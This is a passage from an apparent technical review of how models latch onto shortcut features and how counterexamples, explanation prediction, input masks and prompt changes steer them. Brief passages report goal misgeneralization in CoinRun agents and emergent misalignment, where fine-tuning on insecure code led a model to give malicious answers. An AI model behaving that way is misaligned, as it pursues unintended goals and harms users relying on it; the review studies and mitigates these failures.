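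Adding examples from the third cell failed systematically when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of roughly 330,000 to 1. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying. The third cell hardly helped when the shortcut was a transformation of the whole text, such as leetspeak. This fits the hypothesis, tested in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends both on how easily the feature can be extracted and on how much evidence the training data gives for it. If so, an intended feature that is hard to extract needs more evidence, which here probably means examples from all four cells.

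### The coin-collecting agent

The best-known use of counterexamples comes from reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

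The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%.

"Go to the wall" would also explain the agent's behaviour, so the researchers tested it against "move right" by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going, which favours "move right".

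Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere, so the counterexamples don't have to cover every position. But in a maze where the reward was cheese near the top-right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

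Varying one feature also leaves other ambiguities in place. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. When the researchers then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It could have learned to look for lines only from levels that separate colour from shape.

The share of separating examples needed varies between tasks, so 2% is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels in two of their three maze games and 1% in the third. In the third game, training for substantially longer showed the agent more separating levels at the same share, but this helped only slightly.

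They had more success with a method that stores levels where the agent has high regret and trains on them repeatedly. Regret is the best possible score minus the agent's actual score. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the method repeats the separating levels without anyone having to identify the shortcut. In the corner maze, this worked when 1% of the levels were separating levels. The best version, which calculated the highest possible score exactly, worked in all three games at every non-zero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

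The best possible score can be calculated exactly in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. A practical version of the method estimates it from the agent's own past results. In the game with keys and chests, one such version did worse than ordinary training. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the levels that separated the features, so the estimates of regret were unreliable.

### When the shortcut is unknown

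A developer who hasn't considered language as a possible feature can still separate it from the label by editing the intended feature. If she rewrites a passage of Spanish code as Spanish prose and changes the label to Y, the two passages have different labels but share a language, along with every other property the edit didn't change. *AutoCAD* (2022) automates this kind of editing. In one of its case studies, a model had relied too much on words such as "not" and "refuses", and training on the edited examples corrected its predictions. The method depends on edits that change only the intended feature.

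Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for the shortcut itself. Their method needs a labelled dataset, a trained text classifier and language models to propose and edit examples:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for the word "never".
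2. The method runs these programs on the data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of it.
3. It then tests whether the classifier uses each pattern. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning, and the pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability of the associated label drops.
4. The programs sort the training data into groups by pattern and label, and the researchers use these groups to retrain the classifier with less reliance on the shortcut.

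The method found ten patterns in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The patterns included overlapping words and negation. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of its associated label tenfold, but neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut.

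Retraining raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a set of conflict cases for word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0%. On a dataset of online comments, the method raised BERT's accuracy at detecting toxicity from 59.0% to 71.8% in the group with the lowest accuracy. An earlier method that relied on human labels for the groups reached a similar 70.1%. The best way to retrain differed between the two tasks, so a developer would still need some conflict cases to choose one.

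The method can only find patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes many shortcuts based on topic or style. It also relies on existing examples in which the shortcut is wrong, and perfectly ambiguous data has none. The Spanish-code dataset, for example, has no Spanish prose or English code, so two of the four groups in step 4 would be empty. An optional filter could even discard language, treating it as part of the definition of X, because every X passage is in Spanish.

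Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to remove a shortcut without naming it or finding counterexamples. Their method, GRASP, needs only the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA, a technique that learns a small change $\Delta W$ to each of many weight matrices.
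2. Find the strongest single direction in each change. The singular value decomposition gives it as a pair of unit vectors, $u$ and $v$.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, removing that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g \;\leftarrow\; g-\langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

The idea is that a shortcut common to all the examples pushes the weights in the same direction every time, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. Removing the strongest direction should block the shortcut and leave most of the task intact. The model keeps whatever it had already learned about the shortcut feature, because the method blocks only new changes.

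The main tests used data that makes models behave badly outside the training subject, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to general questions:

| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary fine-tuning | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
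| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning answers up 13.7 points | Up 6.1 points | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

The results for misaligned answers exclude incoherent ones. With incoherent answers included, the rate for insecure code fell from 59.1% to zero. The financial result is less impressive than it looks, because the model scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning. GRASP reduced the damage, but the model would have given better financial advice without the training.

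GRASP depends on three assumptions: the shortcut has a consistent effect across examples, the task is varied, and the shortcut surprises the pretrained model more than the task does, so it produces larger gradients. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where these assumptions were plausible. Telling code from prose is a simple task that probably isn't varied enough, so the strongest direction could be the intended feature or a mixture of content and language. The theorem then gives no guarantee, but the algorithm still removes that direction. The same could happen to a developer who wants to teach a consistent manner, such as politeness. The paper suggests inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

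Removing a feature can also be a mistake even when it really is a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that "not" may be a misleading clue to contradiction, but a model can't understand the sentence without it. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that in linear regression with fewer training examples than features, dropping a spurious feature can lower accuracy because it changes the model's inductive bias. Counterexamples avoid some of these problems because they let the model keep a feature and learn when it matters.

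### When examples are the wrong tool

Some conflict cases are too rare to collect. To train a monitor for sycophancy, a developer might need sycophantic replies to users who didn't want validation, and her model may almost never produce them. She could have another model write some, but if all her counterexamples are artificial, the monitor could learn to detect signs of artificial writing instead of sycophancy.

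Some examples that separate the features are dangerous to create. An agent that controls real machinery can't practise on cases where the wrong choice would injure someone. A simulator solves this only if it reproduces the features that conflict. The regret-based method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues has the same requirement, because it assumes that the agent can train in levels where those features conflict once the method has found them.

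Adding levels with moved coins also assumes that the reward in those levels is correct, and sometimes nobody can provide a correct label. In *CoinRun*, the agent that the paper credits with learning the right goal continued training on such levels without reward information, so unlabelled conflict cases may still be useful. Wrong labels are worse than no labels because they penalise accurate answers. If the engineer who labels programs misses a subtle bug, a model that has learned to recognise correct programs gets a large loss for marking the program incorrect, and training pushes it towards predicting what the engineer would say.

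## Training models to predict explanations

When nobody can label examples where the features conflict, a developer can still write down which feature matters. One way to teach this to a model is to train it to predict an explanation for each example as well as the answer. In experiments with game-playing agents, the explanations an agent was trained to predict determined which of three perfectly correlated features it followed, even though they did not affect its rewards.

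### Explanation and generalisation in people

The idea came from psychology. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) reports five experiments on explanations that refer to a purpose, such as "people have hearts because hearts pump blood." Participants generally accepted such an explanation only if the purpose had helped to cause the thing being explained, through a process that follows a predictable pattern. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that explanations highlight information likely to help with later predictions and interventions.

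In *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization* (2010), Williams and Lombrozo asked people to learn invented categories. People who had to explain as they learned were more likely to discover a broad rule behind the categories than people who described the items, thought aloud or studied freely. In later experiments, however, explaining hindered learning when the pattern had exceptions.

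*Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014) came closest to testing a choice between ambiguous features. All participants learned both how a property of a species or artefact works and what it is for. When people explained the property by its function, they were more likely to expect it in other things with the same function. Explaining it by its parts and processes made them more likely to expect it in things that shared those, but this effect was weaker. Everyone had the same information, so the type of explanation influenced which shared feature people generalised from.

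### The odd-one-out experiment

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, looked for a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Their agent moves around a small two-dimensional room containing four objects. It gets a reward of 1 for walking onto the odd one out and 0 for any other object. The objects vary in colour (19 options), shape (11), texture (6) and type of position, such as a corner. In the ordinary version, the odd one out is unique in only one respect and all other features come in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four objects.

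The agent processes the image with a visual encoder and a memory. The memory's output then goes to several separate parts of the network, called heads. One head chooses the actions, another estimates future reward, and a third reconstructs the image. Lampinen and colleagues added a head that generates an explanation word by word. Leaving out minor terms, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + 0.033\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}.$$

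During training, the environment supplies two kinds of explanation for the agent to predict. When the agent is next to an object, it predicts a description of the object, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After it chooses an object, it predicts an explanation of why the choice was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent never receives these explanations as input, so it doesn't need them at test time.

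Lampinen and colleagues made the training data ambiguous by changing the rooms so that the target differed from the other three objects in colour, shape and texture, and those three objects matched one another. An agent could earn every reward by using any one of the three features. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique feature.

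The researchers trained agents in four conditions, with three seeds each. One group had no explanations, and the other three had explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The reward was the same in all conditions. Here is how often the agents chose the object with each unique feature in the test rooms:

| Feature | Agents trained without explanations | Agents trained on explanations of this feature |
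|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, then shape, then texture, the same order in which Hermann and Lampinen could recover the features from image networks. Explanations reversed this order and raised the share of texture choices by 71 percentage points. The experiment used only three seeds, but the standard deviation between them was under 3 points in every condition with explanations, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

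### How predicting words can change a choice

The rewards in this experiment don't separate the features, but the explanations partly do. The target is always unique in colour, shape and texture, but the values of these features vary independently. It might be a red striped triangle in one room and a red spotted square in the next. An agent that encodes only colour can't predict which shape word the explanation will contain. If all 11 shapes are equally likely, its average loss on that word can't fall below $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$ nats. An agent that also encodes shape can bring the loss close to zero, so training on shape explanations pushes the encoder and memory to represent shape.

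The explanations still don't force the agent to choose by shape. It could find the object with the unique colour, walk onto it and then name its shape, earning perfect rewards and producing perfect explanations. The explanations must therefore affect the choice through the agent's inductive bias.

Predicting explanations could plausibly change which feature the agent follows by changing the memory it shares with the action head. Suppose the memory represents colour with an amplitude of 3 and shape with an amplitude of 1 (invented numbers), and the action head learns to read both. In a linear model with redundant features, each feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared amplitude, so colour contributes nine times as much as shape. If predicting explanations raises the amplitude of shape to 6, shape contributes four times as much as colour, and the agent follows shape. The reward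 hasn't changed, but shape is now easier for the action head to use. This calculation is simplified because it treats the memory as fixed while the action head learns.

The order of learning fits this account. In the ordinary task, the explanation loss fell substantially before the agents mastered the task, so the memory probably represented the named features well by the time the action head needed them.

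Encoding a feature doesn't seem to be enough to make an agent rely on it. All the agents in the two-dimensional rooms also had to reconstruct the image, which requires some information about shape and texture, but those trained without explanations still favoured colour. Predicting an explanation probably makes a feature more prominent in the agent's memory, or puts it in a form that the action head can use more easily.

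### Which kinds of explanation help

Lampinen and colleagues also tested which aspects of the explanations matter. They ran these ablations on the ordinary task and on a harder one in which agents perform experiments, but not in the ambiguous rooms. The results therefore show what helps an agent learn a task, and are only indirect evidence about what changes which feature it prefers.

In the ordinary two-dimensional task, agents with explanations scored 91.3% and agents without them scored 61.9%. In a three-dimensional version, where the agent can't see all the objects at once, the scores were 92.7% and 29.5%. The agents without explanations mostly learned to use the easy features. In two dimensions, they solved the rooms where position mattered and some of those where colour mattered, but they did not learn shape or texture well.

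Agents benefited from the explanations only when they had to predict them, and receiving the same sentences as input did not help. Agents that both received and predicted the sentences did worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy the words without learning what they referred to. These agents had no earlier knowledge of language, unlike a pretrained language model, which can sometimes use an explanation in its prompt.

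The explanations also had to relate to what the agent was doing. In one condition, on about 10% of steps, the environment gave an explanation chosen at random from those possible in the current room, regardless of the agent's actions. Agents learned the ordinary task much more slowly this way and did not learn the experimentation task at all. Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms gave no benefit in any of the tasks.

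Agents trained with explanations and no image reconstruction did well, while agents trained with reconstruction and no explanations did poorly. This comparison tested whether explanations helped only because they added a training signal, which might improve the agent's memory whatever its content. Reconstruction gives the agent far more information at each step than a short sentence does, so the benefit depended more on which information the agent had to predict than on how much.

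Explanations were unnecessary when the task was easy enough. Agents learned equally fast with and without them if only position and colour could ever be relevant. When only shape and texture could be relevant, agents made some progress without explanations but learned much faster with them.

### Agents that run their own experiments

A fixed preference doesn't help if the relevant feature changes between situations, so Lampinen and colleagues built a task in which the agent has to find the relevant feature itself. Each episode has four trials. A single feature (colour, shape or texture) determines the reward in all four, but the agent can't see which one.

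1. In each of the first three trials, no object is unique. The agent can use a "magic wand" once, to change the colour, shape or texture of one object.
2. It then picks an object. If the object is unique in the relevant feature, the agent gets a reward of 1.
3. In the last trial, it has no wand, and one object is unique in each feature. Picking the right one gives a reward of 10.

In the easier version, all four objects start out identical. If the agent changes one object's colour and gets a reward for picking it, colour is the relevant feature. The harder version starts with the features in pairs, such as two red objects and two blue ones. Turning a red object blue leaves only one red object, so the agent has to pick that one instead of the one it changed.

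Agents trained with explanations scored 96.9% on the easy version and 90.5% on the hard version. Those trained without explanations scored about 24% on both, roughly the same as picking one of the four objects at random. The explanations in this task named the relevant feature, for example "the dimension is shape". Agents that predicted only descriptions of objects did not learn the hard version, while agents that predicted only the reasons for reward made some progress.

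At test time, the agent has to infer the feature from its own results. In the first three trials of each episode, it can create the kind of examples that a developer would otherwise have to add to the training data. The explanations taught the agent how to use these examples.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanations also work on an agent that can't try out actions during training. The agents learned to imitate the recorded actions of a hand-written expert program, and predicted explanations as an additional output.

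Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test with perfectly correlated colour, shape and texture. The agents again followed whichever feature their training explanations had mentioned, and the researchers describe this generalisation as nearly perfect. Explanations can therefore change a feature preference even when the agent only imitates a fixed set of examples. Because language models also learn mostly from recorded text, the researchers consider the result relevant to them.

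Imitating a recorded expert was also enough for agents to learn to experiment. The expert tested colour, shape and texture in that order until it found the relevant one. After imitating it, agents could run such experiments on combinations of features they had never seen. They could also handle rooms where all three features started in pairs, although at most two did in training. Agents that did not predict explanations learned and generalised less well.

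The two studies use the same family of rooms and automatically generated sentences, and share several researchers. They show that the effect doesn't depend on one training method, but they don't show that it carries over to very different tasks. The 2022 paper notes that its agents needed many repetitions of similar explanations, whereas a person can learn from a single one.

### Penalising the wrong inputs

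An explanation can also say which parts of the input don't matter, and training can then discourage the model from using them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with input gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when one input number changes slightly. A person marks the irrelevant inputs with a mask $A$, where $A_{nd}=1$ means that input $d$ shouldn't matter in example $n$. If $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, the training loss is

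$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

The middle term is large when the model is sensitive to the marked inputs, and the last term is the usual penalty on large weights $\theta_i$.

In a linear model with two redundant features, the loss on the labels depends only on the sum $w_1+w_2$. Adding a penalty $\lambda w_1^2$ raises the total loss whenever the model uses the first feature. For a given margin, the total loss is then lowest when $w_1=0$ and all the weight is on the second feature. Unlike explanation prediction, the penalty gives the intended rule a lower training loss than the shortcut.

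Ross and colleagues tested the method on 5-by-5-pixel colour images. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could classify perfectly with either rule, but it learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training. When they penalised sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

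Switching the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule took annotations on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 annotated examples were enough when every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings, the network learned a mixture of the two rules. Penalising the corners lowered accuracy when training data was scarce. The top-row rule may be harder to learn, since the corners can match in 4 ways, while the top-row pixels can differ in 24.

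A second test used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random at test time. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. With a penalty for relying on the squares, the network did as well as the same network trained and tested on plain digits, which scored 96%.

The method has a variant for cases where nobody knows which inputs to mark. It trains a network normally, finds the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains a second network with a penalty for relying on those inputs. Repeating this gives a set of classifiers that rely on different inputs. The procedure needs no counterexamples, but it does need an expert who can recognise which classifier uses the right rule. In the coloured images, the second network found the top-row rule. The third had no good rule left to learn and did no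 better than chance.

### Turning language into a mask

Marking inputs by hand is slow, and a sentence may contain the same information. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a language model to translate a user's sentence into a mask. It learns by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. These demonstrations are often ambiguous. A person who guides a robot arm along a curved path may want it to avoid a laptop, stay close to her, or do something else.

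The user adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model GPT-4o reads this along with a description of the scene, which consists of 19 numbers for positions and rotations. It sets $m_j=1$ if number $j$ matters and $m_j=0$ if it doesn't. Training then adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the predicted reward $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\bigr|\right]$$

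Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $s$ is a state of the scene, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with noise added to its $j$-th number. The reward model also takes the instruction as an ordinary input.

Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward gave the better of two robot paths a higher score. A model that received the instruction only as input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one trained with the penalty. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked when the masks were correct but did poorly with masks from GPT-4o, because one wrong entry can remove information the model needs. With the penalty, the model can still use a wrongly masked number if the demonstrations strongly support it.

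The instruction can also be ambiguous. If the user only says "Stay away", another language model, GPT-5, compares her demonstration with the shortest path to infer what she wanted to avoid. Its suggestions included the right instruction in 76.4% of cases. Using GPT-5 this way raised the precision of the masks (the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant) from 0.53 to 0.71. Recall (the share of relevant numbers that the masks included) fell from 0.91 to 0.88, although the paper reports that all the measures improved.

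The clarified instructions also helped the reward model on new preferences, but Hwang and colleagues trained it on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification. A user would not know which round that was, so the result is somewhat optimistic. The researchers also tested the masking method on a real robot arm, using fully specified instructions and 1,200 demonstrations. The paths chosen with masks from GPT-4o had 44.8% less regret than those chosen without masks.

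Masks and gradient penalties both require someone to divide each input into relevant and irrelevant parts. This is easy for a laptop's position but hard for the developer's passages of Spanish code. She could mark the comments as irrelevant, but a variable name such as "contador" shows both that the passage is in Spanish and that it contains code. Ross and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with single pixels and the numbers that represent words, which mean little to a person on their own. An explanation that the model has to predict can name a feature without marking where it is in the input.

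### Explanations as extra labels

The odd-one-out agents may have learned only from having an extra label to predict, not from explanations as such. The sentences come from fixed templates, with one word for each possible colour, shape or texture. The agents started with no knowledge of language, so "striped" was at first an arbitrary symbol to them. One tag for the texture and another for whether the choice was right would carry almost the same information as the full sentence.

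Comparing sentences with bare tags would test this directly, but neither of the two odd-one-out papers does so. The closest ablation taught agents the properties through a separate task. In half the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and got a reward for choosing the red object. This did not help it learn the odd-one-out task, so learning the properties separately did not replace predicting them during the task. The ablation doesn't show that sentences were better than tags. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predictions without language could serve the same purpose if they highlighted the same features.

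For these agents, the explanations probably do act as extra labels. The result is still nontrivial, because labels given only on ordinary training examples determine what the agent does on unlabelled conflict cases.

This reading affects how a developer should write her explanations. Suppose she adds "because it contains code" to every X and "because it is prose" to every Y. Each label then always has the same explanation, so a model can predict both perfectly from the language of the passage. If the explanations instead vary with the content, for example "because it defines a function" or "because it contains a loop", a model that encodes only the language can't predict which one applies, just as an agent that encodes only colour can't name the shape.

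A pretrained model might respond to the fixed sentence anyway, because it already connects the word "code" with the feature. The odd-one-out experiments can't test this, since their agents had no such knowledge. They also don't show whether a general explanation would help when nobody can give a specific one, such as when an engineer hasn't found the bug and so can't write "because the loop stops one step too early".

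### Evidence from language models

Language models can also learn to predict explanations, but most of the evidence is about accuracy rather than which feature a model uses. If a model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation can affect that answer only by changing the weights during training, much as in the odd-one-out agents.

The results on accuracy are mixed. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me How It's Done*, fine-tuned language models of several sizes on data with explanations of the answers. The explanations improved performance and allowed the models to solve some tasks they otherwise couldn't. Smaller models benefited more from detailed explanations, while larger ones gained nearly as much from explanations of any form or length. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) also reported that fine-tuning with explanations improves classification.

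Other experiments showed little or no gain. In a 2021 study that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found no improvement from using explanations as training targets in language tasks. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) looked at models that identify how two things in a text are related. Explanations written by people helped when the language model's weights were frozen, but the gains were small and unstable when all the weights could change. With frozen weights, explanations corrupted by replacing words did about as well as the originals after a search for suitable replacements, so the meaning of the explanations can't have been the only source of the gain.

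No one seems to have directly replicated the odd-one-out result in a language model, with perfectly correlated features and explanations used only as training targets. The developer could do this with her dataset. She could fine-tune one set of copies to write "X, because it defines a function", a second to write "X, because the comments are in Spanish", and a third to write only the label. She would vary the details named in the explanations from passage to passage, then compare all three sets on Spanish prose and English code. A fourth set, trained to predict short tags instead of sentences, would show whether the wording adds anything.

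## Instructions and explanations in the prompt

The odd-one-out agents gained nothing from explanations given only as input. But a pretrained language model has already learned what words mean, so a developer can put an instruction or explanation in the prompt without changing the weights. Si and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using prompts with ambiguous examples. They ran the experiments in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, so the figures are out of date, but the design is still a useful guide to what to measure.

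### One prompt and four ways to change it

The basic prompt has 16 examples, eight for each label, in random order. Here is a shortened version with invented reviews:

```
Input: A moving film with a superb cast. Label: 1
Input: The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. Label: 0
Input: I laughed from the first scene to the last. Label: 1
Input: An overpriced pizza, and burnt too. Label: 0
Input: The best noodles in town. Label:
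```

The label 1 could mean "positive" or "about a film". The last review is a conflict case, which the model should label 1 if it goes by sentiment and 0 if it goes by topic. A user who wants topic can change the prompt in four ways:

| Change | What the prompt then contains |
|---|---|
| Meaningful label words | "A moving film with a superb cast. Source? movie" and "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. Source? other" |
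| Instruction | A line above the examples, such as "Decide whether the review is about a film or a restaurant. Answer 1 for a film and 0 for a restaurant." |
| Explanations | "A moving film with a superb cast. The review is from IMDB movie reviews. Therefore, the answer is 1." |
| Separating examples | Conflict cases in place of half the examples, such as "A dull film with a wooden cast. Label: 1" and "Wonderful dumplings. Label: 0" |

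The explanations come from a template with one fixed sentence for each label. Because they come before the labels, the model also writes an explanation for the test review before answering, so it has to state the review's source first.

Si and colleagues tested each change separately and measured the share of their 1,200 conflict cases in which the model followed the intended feature.

### What the models preferred without help

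One of the two models, davinci, was a base model, trained only to predict text. The other, text-davinci-002, had also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Si and colleagues gave them four tasks. The default feature in each was the one the dataset normally labels, and the alternatives included length, capital letters and the source of the text. This is how often the models followed the default feature, averaged over the alternatives:

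| Task | Default feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Sentiment | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Online comments | Toxicity | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Inference | Whether the second sentence follows from the first | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Question answering | Whether the answer is yes or no | 38.2% | 73.4% |

On inference and question answering, the base model usually followed the alternative feature and the instruction-tuned model usually followed the default one. For example, when the base model could sort sentence pairs by logic or by whether they came from government documents, it used the source 88.5% of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. The two models also differed in their pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

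The review average also obscures a difference between the models. Both almost always chose sentiment over length or punctuation, but the base model chose sentiment over topic only 56.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the instruction-tuned model.

### The average effects

The next table gives the percentage-point change in the share of conflict cases where the models followed the intended feature. The figures for the default feature leave out reviews, where the models already followed sentiment nearly every time.

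| | Base model, towards the alternative | Tuned model, towards the alternative | Base model, towards the default | Tuned model, towards the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 46.9% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Label words | +15.6 | +24.4 | +11.9 | +7.1 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 | +1.6 | +12.2 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 | +14.4 | +6.9 |
| Separating examples | +18.6 | +21.1 | +12.9 | +9.4 |

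Instructions had almost no effect on the base model, which had never been trained to treat the start of a text as a command. It responded much better to label words and explanations, which put the information next to each example.

Label words, instructions and explanations all moved the tuned model further towards the alternative than separating examples did. This is surprising if in-context learning works like ordinary training, because only the separating examples contain evidence against the default feature. It makes more sense if the model partly uses the prompt to recognise a task it already knows. "Source? movie" identifies such a task quickly, whereas the model has to work out the task from a list of zeros and ones.

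### Where steering failed

Even with explanations, the tuned model followed the alternative on only 64% of conflict cases. That average combines features it switched to almost completely with others it hardly used. Here is how often it followed each alternative to sentiment in the reviews:

| Intended feature | No help | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
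| Topic | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 3.4% | 14.6% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Si and colleagues conclude that these methods work less well against a strong preference. That is true on average, but three of the four changes almost completely reversed the preference for sentiment over topic, which was also strong. The kind of feature seems to matter as much as the strength of the preference. Topic is part of a review's meaning, while a full stop or exclamation mark adds little to it. The researchers suspect that some shallow features, such as word overlap between two sentences, are harder for models to recognise.

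In the punctuation test with separating examples, half of the 16 examples in the prompt were conflict cases. Punctuation predicted all 16 labels, and sentiment predicted only eight, which is no better than chance. The model still followed sentiment on 98% of conflict cases. Counterexamples in a prompt don't change the model's weights as they would in fine-tuning.

The 49.5% for explanations and punctuation is also hard to interpret, because a model that wrote the same explanation for every review would score 50%, and the published tables don't give the two conflict cells separately. Some of the large average gain from explanations may therefore come from cases where the model stopped using sentiment without starting to use the intended feature.

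The best method also varied unpredictably. In one question-answering test, the intended feature was whether the question began with a form of "be" or a form of "do". The tuned model followed this feature 20.3% of the time without help, 16.5% with an instruction and 99.9% with the label words "be" and "do". One plausible reason is that the model can treat the labels 1 and 0 as yes and no and keep answering the question, which it can't do with "be" and "do".

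### Does it matter what the explanation says?

Adding explanations makes the prompt longer and gets the model to write something before it answers, as well as naming a feature. Either of the first two changes could affect the answer whatever the explanations say. Si and colleagues' results allow a comparison that holds the format constant, because they wrote explanations for both features in three of the tasks. This is how often the tuned model followed the alternative:

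| Task | Explanations name the default | Explanations name the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 39.4% | 86.5% |
| Inference | 25.2% | 61.5% |
| Question answering | 18.0% | 53.1% |

The gaps of 35 to 47 points are good evidence that the named feature matters, since both sets of prompts have an explanation in the same place.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of mismatched explanations on GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model. The six tasks included answering commonsense questions, detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and solving school maths problems. Each prompt had six examples that the model had got wrong without help. The explanations came from the model itself, another language model or, for two tasks, people. The study measured accuracy and did not use conflict cases, so it is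 only indirect evidence about feature preferences.

The researchers then kept the examples but gave each one an explanation written for a different example from the same task. On average across the tasks, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with the models' own explanations, 5.2 with human-written ones, 6.4 with those from o3-mini and 10.2 with those from GPT-4o-mini. Explanations from another task, such as an explanation of a logical expression attached to a maths problem, lowered accuracy in all six tasks, by 7.5 points on average.

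These drops are relative to matched explanations, so they don't show whether a mismatched explanation is worse than none. Combining several of the paper's results gives a rough answer:

| Task and source of explanations | No explanations | Matched | Swapped | No examples, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions, GPT-4o-mini | 67.1% | 92.6% | 74.5% | 80.6% |
| Sarcasm, o3-mini | 58.7% | 81.6% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
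| Inference, people | 72.4% | 76.2% | 65.6% | 59.1% |

Prompts with swapped explanations still did better than prompts without explanations in the first two tasks, but worse in the inference task. This comparison is rough because the prompts without explanations used a different selection of examples. The benefit in the first two tasks may come from writing out some reasoning, since the prompts with explanations also asked the model to explain its answer, and models given no examples did about as well or better when told to think step by step.

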